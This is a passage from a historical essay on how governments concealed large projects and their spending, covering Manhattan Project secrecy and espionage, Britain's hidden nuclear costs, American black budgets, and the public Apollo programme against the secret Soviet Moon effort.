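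- Security officers read contractors' letters and even the statements they filed when selling shares to the public.
- Los Alamos was "Site Y" in correspondence, plutonium was "94", and the physicist Arthur Compton was "A. H. Comas".

Some scientists also kept the project's purpose out of their paperwork. *The Smyth Report* warns that records from the early years often leave out plutonium and the bomb for security reasons.

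Officials used cover stories where silence would have seemed odd. At the Oak Ridge plant that separated uranium with magnets, they gave workers a plausible but false account of the process and its product. When the first bomb test lit up the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, the nearby air base announced that an ammunition store had exploded.

Remote sites helped, but only Los Alamos was isolated enough for the Army to keep it almost entirely out of the newspapers. Building Hanford meant taking land from many families, some of whom went to court. Rumours spread, local papers criticised the project, and the Army's engineer there, Franklin Matthias, visited local service clubs to try to calm people. The government's Office of Censorship advised against suppressing all this news, because complete silence about something everyone nearby could see would attract more attention. Local papers could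 therefore report on the land cases if they did not mention what the land was for or link Hanford to the other sites.

Scientists disliked compartmentalisation more than any other rule. In June 1943 Groves, Compton and the Los Alamos director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, agreed on what information the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories could exchange. The information had to help both laboratories, and only named people could exchange it. The agreement excluded subjects such as bomb design and production schedules. For the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago. Inside Los Alamos, Oppenheimer sought a compromise between the free discussion most scientists wanted and Groves's much stricter system, as his memo in Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* shows.

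Edward Condon, a physicist from the Westinghouse laboratories, left Los Alamos after a month, saying that compartmentalisation was like working with "three hands tied behind your back". Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the policy had delayed the project by eighteen months, because people who each knew half of an important idea about uranium had been unable to put the halves together. Groves claimed that it made people more efficient by keeping them on their own jobs. Neither claim can be tested, because there was no comparable project run on different rules, and neither man was a neutral witness, since Szilard had long criticised the Army's methods and Groves was defending his own. James Franck, another physicist on the project, conceded in September 1945 that the officers had needed to be strict, but thought the policy had wasted talent and time.

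The Americans also used the policy diplomatically, citing it as a reason to withhold information from British scientists, although Britain was a partner in the work.

### Censorship and leaks

American editors and broadcasters had agreed to follow a voluntary wartime censorship code, and in February 1943 Bush proposed adding atomic energy to it. Groves and the Army's intelligence chief hesitated, fearing that the addition would do more harm than good.

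The Army had good reason to hesitate before asking the press not to write about atomic research, because anyone who read the request could see that the government took the subject seriously. Nathaniel Howard, a former newspaper editor at the Office of Censorship, persuaded the Army that there was no other way to keep the project out of the press. On 28 June 1943 the Office asked every editor and broadcaster in the country to publish nothing about atom smashing, atomic energy or fission, or about the military use of heavy water and cyclotrons. It also listed elements to avoid, including uranium and plutonium. Security staff read some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for anything that got through.

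Several news items about the project appeared in print during the war. In late 1943 a *Washington Post* columnist reported that Truman's committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State. A Spokane newspaper carried the item the same day, and the wire services soon picked it up. At almost the same time, several Tennessee papers quoted the head of the state's military draft, who had mentioned secret work at Oak Ridge on a weapon that might end the war. The Office of Censorship got both stories withdrawn before they spread far. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* ran a travel column by John Raper about a "forbidden city" in New Mexico under Oppenheimer, including local guesses about what he was making there.

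A careful foreign reader could have learned a lot from these articles together, although none of them explained how a bomb would work. They gave the rough cost and location of one site, the military importance of another, and the name of a leading physicist in charge of a third. The earlier evidence about German intelligence suggests that nobody in Berlin connected them.

Most leaks never reached a newspaper. From September 1943 onwards, the project's security staff investigated more than 1,500 cases of "loose talk" or leaked information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. The figure comes from the project's official history, which also records more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling classified material. Most of the 1,500 cases seem to have been accidental. The usual punishment for an employee was a reprimand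 and a reminder of the Espionage Act.

Some of the cases had nothing to do with the project. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235, which they compared unfavourably with the power of God. Investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The total of 1,500 cases therefore depends partly on how hard the investigators looked, and isn't a count of secrets lost.

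Censors could not control radioactive fallout. The Kodak physicist Julian Webb traced spots on some of the company's X-ray film to the cardboard packaging. An Indiana mill had made the cardboard on 6 August 1945 using river water, and the cardboard contained a radioactive form of cerium, which fission produces. Webb concluded that the July test in New Mexico, more than a thousand miles away, had released the material and that rain had washed it into the river. He published this in the *Physical Review* in 1949.

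The mill made that board on the day of the Hiroshima bombing, so the film could not have revealed the project before the government announced it. Kodak was also an unusual outsider, since one of its subsidiaries ran a plant at Oak Ridge. But the discovery showed that a company looking for a manufacturing fault could detect a distant nuclear explosion.

### The spies the official history missed

In late 1944 Groves commissioned a classified history of the project, the *Manhattan District History*, which eventually filled 36 volumes. Only a handful of copies existed, but the Department of Energy has since posted it online. Its security volume counts about 100 suspected espionage cases. According to one page, released in 2014 after officials had overlooked it, quick action in each case had prevented anyone from passing on "any substantial amount of Project information". Aftergood (2014) explains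 in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* that this claim was wrong.

The confidence is understandable, because the security staff had caught real spies. In early 1943 investigators found that Communist sympathisers at the Berkeley laboratory were passing information to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted some of them into harmless posts where it could watch them. In 1944 the FBI discovered a Soviet agent with contacts in the Chicago laboratory, but by then he had sent a good deal of technical information to the Soviet consulate in New York. One American undercover agent worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years.

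The security staff at Los Alamos learned of the Soviet spying there only after the war. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who had come with the British team, gave Soviet intelligence detailed information about the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist who had volunteered his services to the Soviet Union at nineteen, did the same. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant, supplied further material. The historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr, with the former KGB officer Alexander Vassiliev, estimate that spies passed about 10,000 pages of technical material to Moscow. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, copied the American plutonium design.

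Compartmentalisation limits what a spy can learn outside his own job, but it could not stop Fuchs from reporting on his own work on the bomb. Having two sources also helped Soviet scientists check that the design was genuine. The official history judged the security system by the cases the system had detected, so its assessment left out spies whom nobody suspected.

Groves had also deliberately accepted some risk. He later said that finishing the bomb quickly was the overriding consideration, even in deciding whom to clear. In July 1943 he ordered that Oppenheimer, whose brother and wife had been Communists, be cleared despite a counterintelligence officer's doubts. A stricter policy might have excluded Fuchs, a former Communist activist, but it would also have excluded Oppenheimer, who, as far as the evidence shows, gave no secrets to the Soviet Union.

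### What each audience knew before Hiroshima

Atomic Archive puts the project's peak workforce at about 130,000, slightly above Patterson's figure for February 1945. The table lists those workers alongside the other groups who might have learned the project's purpose.

| Audience | What they knew before 6 August 1945 | What the government kept from them |
|---|---|---|
| People living near the sites | A large, secret war project was there | Its purpose |
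| Most workers | Their own task and workplace | The product, and how the sites were connected |
| Editors and broadcasters | Atomic energy was a forbidden subject | Whether a bomb project existed, and how far it had got |
| Most of Congress | Rumours, or at most a secret project with a large budget | Its purpose |
| The seven leaders briefed in 1944 | The bomb, its cost and its likely power | Most technical content |
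| Germany | Apparently nothing definite about the bomb project | Its existence, scale and methods |
| The Soviet Union | The project's existence and purpose, and much of the bomb's design | Some technical content |

The United States kept the Manhattan Project's existence secret from Germany and its purpose secret from most Americans, but neither was much of a secret from the Soviet Union. Stalin already knew about the programme when Truman told him at the Potsdam conference in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*.

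### Why the bomb became public and Bletchley Park did not

Truman announced the bomb on 6 August, hours after the attack on Hiroshima became known in Washington. Six days later newspapers carried the Smyth Report, by the physicist Henry Smyth. It explained the physics, described the main methods of making bomb material and named the organisations involved, but left out the details of bomb design.

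Groves had enforced the project's secrecy for three years, but he supported releasing the Smyth Report. He expected tens of thousands of former workers and many reporters to start talking, and thought an official account would show them what they could safely discuss. He feared that without one, scattered disclosures would start a dispute among scientists that would reach Congress. Other officials argued that citizens needed some understanding of a weapon that would affect national policy, and that the Soviet Union could discover most of the report's contents on its own.

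The historian Michael Gordin argues that Groves underestimated how much he was revealing in the report. Groves was guarding the most advanced technical details, but even a general outline was valuable to Soviet engineers, who did not know which of several methods would work at full scale. They used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as an introduction for the thousands of people joining their project. Stolen documents filled in many of the gaps. Gordin's argument about the outline is convincing, but Soviet spies had already supplied so much that it is hard to say how much time the report saved.

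Britain, by contrast, kept its wartime codebreaking secret long after the war. By early 1945, some 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, a country house north-west of London, to read enemy messages, including those Germany enciphered with its Enigma machines. Almost all of them said nothing about it for decades. The British public first learned the story in 1974 from *The Ultra Secret*, a memoir by Frederick Winterbotham, an air force officer who had organised the distribution of the decoded messages. A French intelligence officer had published an account of the Enigma work a year earlier.

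Bletchley's secret was easier to keep than the Manhattan Project's because Bletchley needed no new industrial towns and employed less than a tenth as many people. The larger difference was how each government used what it had built. Dropping an atomic bomb revealed that it existed, and afterwards the United States could frighten an opponent with the bomb only if the opponent knew about it. Codebreaking, by contrast, works only while the other side trusts its ciphers. Many countries kept using cipher machines after 1945, and Britain wanted to go on reading their messages. British officials also worried that Germans who learned the truth would claim they had not been fairly beaten.

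Domestic politics also affected what stayed secret. American codebreakers had read Japan's diplomatic messages before the war and had similar reasons for staying silent, but a congressional inquiry into the attack on Pearl Harbor made their success public in 1945 and 1946. The British Parliament held no inquiry that would have exposed Bletchley.

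## 1945–2013: secret spending in peacetime democracies

In wartime, appeals to patriotism usually stopped reporters and members of Congress from asking about secret projects. Such appeals worked less well after 1945, when opposition parties had good reason to expose waste and governments could no longer use the war to excuse it. Even so, the British and American governments kept funding large weapons and intelligence programmes without telling most legislators what the money bought. British ministers used vague budget headings and refused to answer questions. In the United States, Congress itself passed laws that allowed secret spending.

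### Britain's atomic bomb

British scientists had helped build the American bomb, and Clement Attlee, who became Prime Minister in July 1945, hoped the two countries would keep working together. In August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which banned sharing nuclear information, even with allies. Attlee's government had already begun preparing to work without American help. In December 1945 his cabinet committee on atomic energy authorised a reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, to make plutonium, according to the British Academy's *Chronology* of British nuclear decisions.

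In October 1946 Hugh Dalton, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, and Stafford Cripps, the trade minister, told Prime Minister Clement Attlee's atomic energy committee that Britain could not afford £30–40 million for a uranium enrichment plant. Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, insisted that Britain must have its own bomb, and he prevailed. On 8 January 1947 a new committee of Attlee and five other ministers authorised work on atomic weapons at its only meeting. Dalton and Cripps were left out, which was "no coincidence" according to the History of Government blog's *What's the Context?* (2022). Attlee risked being refused the money by his own Chancellor, much as Vannevar Bush had feared in 1942 that a committee of Congress would refuse to pay for the American bomb.

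The programme's existence was never a very deep secret. In November 1945 Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, told the House of Commons he took it as agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs, and nobody contradicted him. The government officially announced the programme on 12 May 1948, sixteen months after deciding to build the bomb. The Minister of Defence, A. V. Alexander, was asked about modern weapons in general and replied that all types were being developed, "including atomic weapons". Hansard (1948), the official record of Parliament, shows that he refused to add anything. When Emrys Hughes, a Labour MP, asked in 1949 about further spending on the bomb, Alexander sent him a copy of the 1948 answer (Hansard, 1949).

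From then on, the main thing the government hid from Parliament was the cost. A few weeks before the announcement, the Minister of Supply had told Hughes that he could not compare spending on the bomb with spending on industrial atomic energy, because almost all the research served both (Hansard, 1948). This was partly true, since bombs and power stations use the same physics and many of the same materials. But without that comparison, nobody outside the government could tell what the bomb cost.

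Churchill returned to power in October 1951, and in December officials explained to him how Attlee's governments had concealed the spending. In October 1952, three weeks after Britain's first atomic test, Churchill told the Commons he was "rather astonished" that well over £100 million had been spent without Parliament's knowledge, according to Hansard (1952). When Hughes asked five days later what he would do to give Parliament more control, Churchill said he was content to follow the previous government's precedent.

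In the same exchange, another MP, Sir Herbert Williams, objected that the money had not been hidden. He said the Ministry of Supply's Estimates, the published spending requests on which the Commons votes, contained exactly £100 million for the current year, and any member could have looked it up. But Williams was talking about 1952, while Churchill meant what Attlee's governments had spent. The two accounts are also compatible, because Parliament had approved the money, but members could not tell from the general heading how much of it was for a bomb.

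Churchill's complaint was at odds with his own record. In March 1944 he had refused to let even the ministers for the Army, Navy and Air Force know about the bomb project, as *The Nuclear Certificate* recounts. His cabinet decided in July 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb but didn't tell the public until February 1955. In 1956 a Conservative minister again refused to say what nuclear weapons had cost. Hughes reminded him of Churchill's attack on Labour, but the minister still gave no figure, according to Hansard (1956).

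Ministers also hid nuclear costs through the way they presented the accounts. Hansard (1960) shows that by 1960 the government published the Atomic Energy Authority's spending only after subtracting certain receipts, which it kept secret. Readers therefore could not work out the Authority's gross spending. As late as 1993 the Ministry of Defence deliberately avoided listing nuclear costs separately in its Estimates, according to Hansard (1993).

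The Soviet government knew more than the House of Commons about at least part of Britain's bomb programme. As Brown explains in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, Donald Maclean was the diplomat who officially told Washington that Britain would build the bomb. Maclean was a Soviet agent and defected in 1951. Klaus Fuchs, who had spied at Los Alamos, had also returned to Britain to work on the programme.

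### Chevaline

In the late 1960s Britain put American Polaris missiles on its submarines, just as the Soviet Union was building missile defences around Moscow. British officials began to study how to get warheads past them. In 1968 Lord Rothschild, dissenting from an official inquiry, warned that improving Polaris would mean "additional open-ended expenditure". In October 1973 the Conservative Prime Minister Edward Heath and three colleagues nevertheless approved development of the upgrade that became Chevaline.

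Harold Wilson's Labour government took over the project about four months later. In November 1974 Wilson assured his full cabinet that the planned improvements were "relatively cheap". Labour had just won an election after renouncing a new generation of strategic nuclear weapons. Chevaline arguably kept that promise, since the missiles stayed the same, but voters could not judge this because they had not heard of it. The British Academy gives the later estimates:

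| Date | Estimated cost | Who received the figure |
|---|---|---|
| July 1974 | About £170 million over ten years | Ministers on the defence committee |
| 1977 | £810 million (£494 million in 1972 prices) | The Prime Minister and a small group of ministers |
| January 1980 | £1 billion (£530 million in 1972 prices) | Parliament |

Inflation explains most of the increase between 1977 and 1980, but not the increase since 1974. Even if the first estimate was already in 1972 prices and left out the £50 million spent by then, the real cost had more than doubled.

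Francis Pym, the Conservative Defence Secretary, disclosed Chevaline to Parliament on 24 January 1980. A week later he refused to give yearly figures because they would indicate the project's timetable. He also said that development was nearly complete and spending was past its peak (Hansard, 1980), so it was too late for MPs to save much by cancelling it. In May a minister told the House of Lords that the money had come from Vote 2 of Class I of the defence Estimates (Hansard, 1980), but this was of little use without the amounts.

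Secrecy clearly hid the rise in cost, but it may not have caused it. In 1982 ministers attributed the rise to the expense of developing and running a system that only Britain used, and gave this as a reason to buy the American Trident missile (Hansard, 1982). An open programme would have had the same problem, but MPs could have asked much earlier whether the upgrade was still worth having at several times the price. Because the programme was secret, only a handful of ministers could ask.

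The episode led the Commons' Public Accounts Committee, which examines how departments spend money, to consider what it should be told about large defence projects. This resulted in arrangements for disclosure, but a memorandum attached to the committee's report accepted that some information might still have to be kept from Parliament, or even from the committee itself, as Defence Secretary George Younger pointed out in Hansard (1987).

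### The CIA Act and the satellites

The Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949 gave the CIA unusual freedom over money. Other departments may transfer money to the agency despite the ordinary laws against moving funds between accounts, and the agency may ignore the usual rules on government spending. For confidential spending, a certificate of the amount signed by the director is legally a sufficient receipt. The Act also exempts the agency from publishing its staff numbers and salaries. These powers let Congress put CIA money in another department's public budget, and that department can then transfer it to the agency.

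One of the largest early projects to benefit from this secrecy was CORONA, which President Eisenhower approved in early 1958. The CIA and the Air Force planned to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit and drop the film to Earth in capsules. Since they could not hide the launches on the California coast, they needed a cover story. The Air Force publicly cancelled its plan for a satellite that returned film, secretly restarted it, and announced a programme of scientific and engineering flights called Discoverer. Some flights were officially meant to test how animals survived in space, and one carried mice.

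Newspapers reported Discoverer's failures from early 1959, about a dozen of them before the first capsule came back in August 1960. It contained an American flag, which the Air Force presented to Eisenhower in front of photographers. About a week later, the next flight secretly returned film that covered more Soviet territory than all earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined.

The cover story explained the launches and the capsules, but it did not have to fool Soviet officials, who could guess what the Americans were doing because a satellite that passes over the poles can eventually photograph most of the Earth. The United States kept the programme secret partly to avoid another public quarrel about overflights, as the Soviet Union had just shot down a U-2 and put its pilot on trial. The Air Force dropped the Discoverer name in 1962 and stopped explaining such launches. CORONA flew until 1972,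 and President Clinton ordered the release of its pictures only in 1995.

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), created in 1961 to run US spy satellites, tried to keep even its name secret. A Senate committee printed the name by mistake in 1973, and journalists soon wrote about the office, but the government did not acknowledge it until September 1992. For nearly twenty years, any interested newspaper reader could know about the office, yet its official secrecy still let officials refuse to discuss its budget or admit that it had one.

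### How a black budget works now

Today an American intelligence programme gets its money in roughly these steps:

1. Each agency writes a classified request that explains its programmes one by one.
2. The House and Senate intelligence committees, which date from the 1970s, examine the requests and authorise amounts. The appropriations committees' defence subcommittees decide how much money to provide. The armed services committees examine the Pentagon's other secret programmes.
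3. The committees put the detailed amounts in a classified annex. Other members of Congress can ask to read it, but they cannot discuss it in public.
4. Both houses vote on a public bill in which most of the money sits under military headings. Some lines have names such as "Selected Activities", and others combine secret and ordinary purchases.
5. After the vote, agencies can move money between programmes only within rules that Congress has set. U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 119-51*, on the intelligence bill for fiscal 2026, restates this limit.

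The Secretary of Defense can restrict reports on a few especially sensitive military programmes to the senior members of the relevant committees. This is the peacetime arrangement closest to the one used for the bomb during the war.

The system gives Congress much more information than the House had in 1944, but a committee can only examine what an agency shows it. In 1994 members of the Senate intelligence committee, who had the necessary clearances and were responsible for checking the NRO's budget, complained publicly that the office had built a headquarters in Virginia for about $300 million without properly telling them. The Pentagon and the CIA reviewed the case and found no intent to mislead, but concluded that the NRO had not presented the cost as budget rules required. Soon afterwards it emerged that the NRO had also accumulated more than $1 billion in unspent money without its overseers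 realising.

### The Statement and Account Clause

The American Constitution allows the government to take money from the Treasury only after Congress appropriates it by law. It also requires "a regular Statement and Account" of all public money to be published from time to time. In the late 1960s William Richardson, a taxpayer from Pennsylvania, asked for the CIA's accounts. When the government refused, he sued, arguing that the CIA Act violated this requirement.

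The wording favours Richardson, because the clause covers *all* public money and makes no exception for intelligence. The government's best historical argument rests on the phrase "from time to time". The drafters chose it over a yearly requirement, and George Mason, one of the delegates, later told Virginia's ratifying convention that its supporters had thought some matters might need secrecy. Mason himself did not think spending should ever be secret. In 1790 Congress also gave President Washington a fund for diplomacy and let him keep some of its uses secret. But the size of the fund was public, so the fund is a better precedent for hiding the details of a budget than for hiding the total.

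The Supreme Court never decided who was right. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974) it ruled five to four that Richardson could not sue, because the secrecy affected him no more than any other taxpayer. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that this might leave nobody able to sue, but wrote that the matter would then belong to Congress and ultimately to the voters. The dissenters thought the government injured a citizen by refusing him a published account to which he was entitled.

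Burger's answer is awkward because voters can't easily punish spending they don't know about. In 1980 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected another challenge, to the CIA's secret payments to lawyers, and held that courts could not enforce the clause against such spending. Later disclosures depended on other laws. In 1997 the CIA revealed a total intelligence budget of $26.6 billion after Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists sued under the Freedom of Information Act. It also published the next year's figure but then stopped.

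### The totals and the 2013 leak

The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 recommended declassifying the intelligence budget, but Congress agreed only to publish a total. Since 2007 the law has required the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, to disclose how much Congress appropriated for the National Intelligence Program, which covers the CIA and other national agencies. Since 2011 the director has also disclosed the amount requested, according to *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*, a page from the director's office. A separate Military Intelligence Program pays for intelligence that supports military operations. The Pentagon publishes that program's total although no law requires it to, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

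In August 2013 the *Washington Post* published parts of the classified intelligence budget request for fiscal year 2013, which Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), had leaked. The request totalled $52.6 billion, and this total was the only part of the leak that the government was already obliged to publish. Congress appropriated $52.7 billion, which automatic spending cuts then reduced to $49.0 billion.

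The breakdown of the request was new. The CIA had asked for $14.7 billion, the NSA for $10.8 billion and the NRO for $10.3 billion, together about two thirds of the total. Many outsiders had assumed that the NSA, which intercepts communications, was the largest agency. The documents also divided the money by purpose, with about $17.2 billion for counterterrorism, and described where intelligence was weak, which would have been the most useful part to a foreign government. The *Post* withheld much of the material after officials raised concerns.

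Congress appropriated $78.1 billion for the national intelligence programme in fiscal 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. The military intelligence programme received $30.9 billion, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*, bringing the total to $109 billion. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence normally publishes no breakdown of the national figure.

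Outsiders can learn very little about any one programme from a budget total. The national figure rose by $4.8 billion in fiscal 2024, fell by $3.2 billion in 2025 and rose by $4.8 billion again in 2026. A new project costing $1 billion a year could have begun in any of those years without outsiders noticing it in the total. A much larger one would be harder to hide. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took 0.4% of national output at their peaks, and the same share today would be roughly $120 billion, more than the two intelligence programmes combined. The size of these budgets also limits how large an AI programme could be concealed within them.

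Large changes in published budget figures at least give outsiders a reason to ask questions. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $50 billion for military intelligence, nearly 50% more than its previous request, but outsiders cannot tell from the published figure why the request grew.

### Protecting capability or hiding overruns

Officials usually defend secret budgets by saying an enemy could draw inferences from them. Spending on a weapon tends to rise during construction and fall near completion, so Pym had a reasonable case for withholding Chevaline's yearly costs. The Ministry of Defence has used almost the same argument for its new Dreadnought submarines. According to the UK Defence Journal, it says detailed budgets and forecasts would help adversaries work out when the submarines will arrive, especially in combination with other public information.

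This is a good argument for hiding the yearly figures but a much weaker one for hiding the total. Pym himself told Parliament that Chevaline would cost about £1 billion but refused to say when the government had spent it. The Pentagon says that publishing its total military intelligence budget puts no classified activity at risk. The British government could probably have told Parliament the total cost of its first bomb too, at least after announcing the programme in 1948.

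CORONA is a stronger case for secrecy. A country that knows what a camera can see and when it will pass overhead can move or cover what it wants to hide. Even so, the pictures stayed secret for more than twenty years after the last flight, by which time the United States had far better satellites.

The evidence that secrecy hides waste is strong in particular cases, such as Chevaline and the NRO's unspent money. It is weaker as a general rule, because secret programmes are hard to compare with similar open ones. In 2024 the Public Accounts Committee warned that Britain's secret programmes probably had problems that Parliament could not see. According to Wired-GOV's *New select committee proposed to provide scrutiny of highly confidential spending* (2024), the committee extrapolated this from the government's performance elsewhere, which is a reasonable inference but not a finding about the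 secret programmes themselves.

Open programmes also cost more than expected. Wellerstein cites a claim by the Project on Government Oversight, an American watchdog group, that Pentagon projects often cost six times their first estimate, a slightly larger overrun than the Manhattan Project's. He also describes a dispute in 2011 over whether American nuclear weapons would cost $200 billion or $700 billion over ten years. The dispute arose because the costs were scattered across many agencies and people disagreed about which figures to trust, and it had little to do with classification.

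Secrecy therefore probably affects how soon outsiders can object to a programme more than how far it overruns. Britain's nuclear programmes cost £10.9 billion in 2024–25, or 18% of the defence budget, and the share may approach a quarter, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MPs press for scrutiny of rising nuclear spending*. The Public Accounts Committee has proposed a new select committee that could examine such spending in private. The United States has had committees of that kind since the 1970s, but the case of the NRO's headquarters suggests that such committees also need a way to check whether they are seeing the full cost.

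## 1957–1989: the Moon race, public in America and secret in the Soviet Union

The American government ran its Moon programme, Apollo, in public while it hid the CORONA spy satellites behind a cover story. The Soviet Union kept its own Moon programme secret. Both countries needed a giant rocket and a lander to reach the Moon, so the technology cannot explain why only one programme was public. The two countries differed in many other ways, so it also helps to compare Apollo with CORONA, two programmes that the same government treated in opposite ways.

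### Why Apollo was public

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 and put the first person, Yuri Gagarin, into orbit in April 1961. The next month, President Kennedy announced the goal of landing a man on the Moon. He wanted to end the impression that America was weak, and he chose a goal impressive enough to do this and distant enough to give American engineers time to overcome the Soviet lead in large rockets. According to The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs*, he was not reacting to a Soviet Moon programme, and the CIA had told his advisers that it did not know whether one existed.

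A Moon landing could change that impression only if people knew about it, whereas CORONA's photographs were useful even if only a few officials saw them. But this only partly explains NASA's openness, because the agency could have prepared in secret and announced the landing once it succeeded. The Soviet Union had done much the same with Gagarin's flight, which it announced when he was already in orbit. American law and the way Congress funded NASA made such secrecy much harder.

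The *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 (Unamended)* (NASA, 1958), which President Eisenhower signed on 29 July 1958, created NASA and required it to provide for "the widest practicable and appropriate dissemination" of information. The word "appropriate" left room for exceptions, and the Act assigned military space projects to the Defense Department. Even so, NASA had a general duty to publish nearly three years before Kennedy set the Moon goal.

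NASA also had to ask Congress for money every year in public documents. These were detailed enough for Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, an American group that promotes space exploration, to reconstruct Apollo's spending half a century later. Nearly all the figures in the society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* come from NASA's budget submissions for fiscal years 1961 to 1974. British MPs had no comparable documents on the cost of their country's bomb in the same period.

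### What Apollo cost and what Americans thought of it

NASA's official total for Apollo was $25.4 billion in the prices of the time, but Dreier (2020) objects in *A Higher-Fidelity Cost Analysis of Project Apollo* that a single sum hides a lot of variation. NASA's whole budget was $5.1 billion in 1964 and $5.3 billion in 1965, according to Scientific American. Apollo's share was more than $3 billion a year from 1964 to 1966, $2–3 billion a year from 1967 to 1969, and less after that, according to approximate figures in Apollo11Space's *The True Cost of Reaching the Moon*.

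Spending started to fall before anyone had landed on the Moon, partly because NASA had finished much of the development work. Congress was also growing uneasy. Some Democrats wanted the money for social programmes, and some Republicans wanted a smaller budget.

These sums are difficult to convert into modern money. The Planetary Society (2019) puts Apollo at $264 billion in 2019 dollars, compared with Stine's $98 billion in 2008 dollars. General inflation between 2008 and 2019 explains only a small part of the gap, so the total depends heavily on what an estimate includes and how it adjusts for prices.

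Launius (2003) writes in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* that the belief that Americans enthusiastically supported Apollo rests on anecdotes. The table below combines poll results from Pessimists Archive's *Most Americans Opposed the Moon Landing*, Gallup (1999), HuffPost, The New Atlantis and Scientific American.

| Date | Question | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
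| 1961 | Kennedy's plan for a Moon landing (Gallup) | 33% | 58% |
| 1964 | Going "all out to beat the Russians" to the Moon (Gallup) | 26% | not reported |
| 1967 | The Moon landing project (Harris) | 43% | 46% |
| April 1970 | Was the landing worth $4 billion a year for nine years? (Harris) | 39% | 56% |
| 1979 | Was the landing worth the cost? | 47% | not reported |
| 1989 | Was the landing worth the cost? | 77% | not reported |

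During the 1960s, support for continuing lunar exploration rose above 50% only in October 1965, and a majority thought Apollo worth the expense only around the first landing in July 1969, according to *The Myth of America's Love Affair with the Moon*. Pollsters asked at irregular intervals and kept changing their wording, so small changes in the results mean little. Harris's 1970 question also implied a total cost of $36 billion, about 40% more than NASA's official figure, which may have reduced favourable answers. Despite these problems, the polls show that this very visible programme usually lacked majority support, though Congress kept paying for it.

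### The Soviet programme and twenty years of denial

The Soviet leadership approved a Moon landing in a top-secret decree of 3 August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's announcement (Siddiqi, 2004, *Soviet Decision to go to the Moon*). According to *Yes, There Was a Moon Race*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Soviet effort had two parts. Project L-1, which the public knew as Zond, aimed to fly cosmonauts around the Moon without landing, and Project L-3 aimed to land them using a giant rocket called the N1.

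Soviet leaders did not have to defend this spending in open hearings, and no law required them to publish results. The bureaus that designed their space rockets also designed missiles, and the state kept those bureaus anonymous. The identity of Sergei Korolev, the engineer who led the space programme, was a state secret until he died in January 1966, according to The Space Review's *The Soviet space program as seen from Washington, 1964–1968*. Secrecy also let officials wait to see how a flight went before deciding what to say about it.

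Soviet officials were open about their general ambition but withheld the hardware, the schedule and the failures. Reason's *The Moon Race Cover-Up* (1979) quotes the cosmonaut Pavel Belyayev, who said of the Moon race in 1965, "We shall see who will be first." In early July 1969 a journalist asked Nikolai Kamanin, who oversaw the cosmonauts, whether a Soviet mission would reach the Moon before Apollo 11. Kamanin would neither confirm nor deny it. He knew that an N1 had exploded on 3 July and that the race was lost, as Air & Space Magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race* recounts.

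In the 1970s Soviet officials convinced many Western journalists that the Soviet Union had never tried to land anyone on the Moon. Walter Cronkite, the best-known newsreader on American television, also repeated this claim. Reason's article argued from known hardware and the cosmonauts' remarks that the race had been real, but described the evidence for a landing programme as less certain than that for a flight around the Moon.

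According to Lindroos's *The Soviet Manned Lunar Program*, the Soviet newspaper *Izvestia* acknowledged the programme on 18 August 1989. Later that year, engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology photographed a Soviet lunar lander at the Moscow Aviation Institute. One of them said there had been widespread scepticism about the race, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Raced to Land on Moon, Photos Reveal*. Little reports that another, Laurence Young, remembered the disclosure as something of an accident.

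Some of the secrecy has outlasted the Soviet Union. About a hundred high-quality colour photographs of the N1 reportedly remain classified, according to The Space Review's *Big little rocket*.

### What American satellites saw

The CIA had far better evidence than the newspapers. In 1963 CORONA satellites photographed barracks for construction troops at Baikonur, the Soviet launch site in Kazakhstan, near the pad from which Gagarin had flown. Large excavations and concrete plants followed. American photo-interpreters at first called the area a support site. By April 1964 they had recognised it as a launch complex, which they named Complex J, and had seen that the work looked nothing like missile-silo construction.

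The satellites had recorded this building work before Soviet leaders decided to attempt a landing. In July 1963 Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, told the British astronomer Bernard Lovell that the country had rejected a crewed landing, at least for the time being. The Space Review concludes that Keldysh was telling the truth, though some in Washington suspected a ruse. That summer the CIA analyst Sayre Stevens also found no evidence of a landing programme, and at the time he was right. When he looked again in 1964, he thought the Soviet Union was more likely preparing a space station, because the builders showed no urgency.

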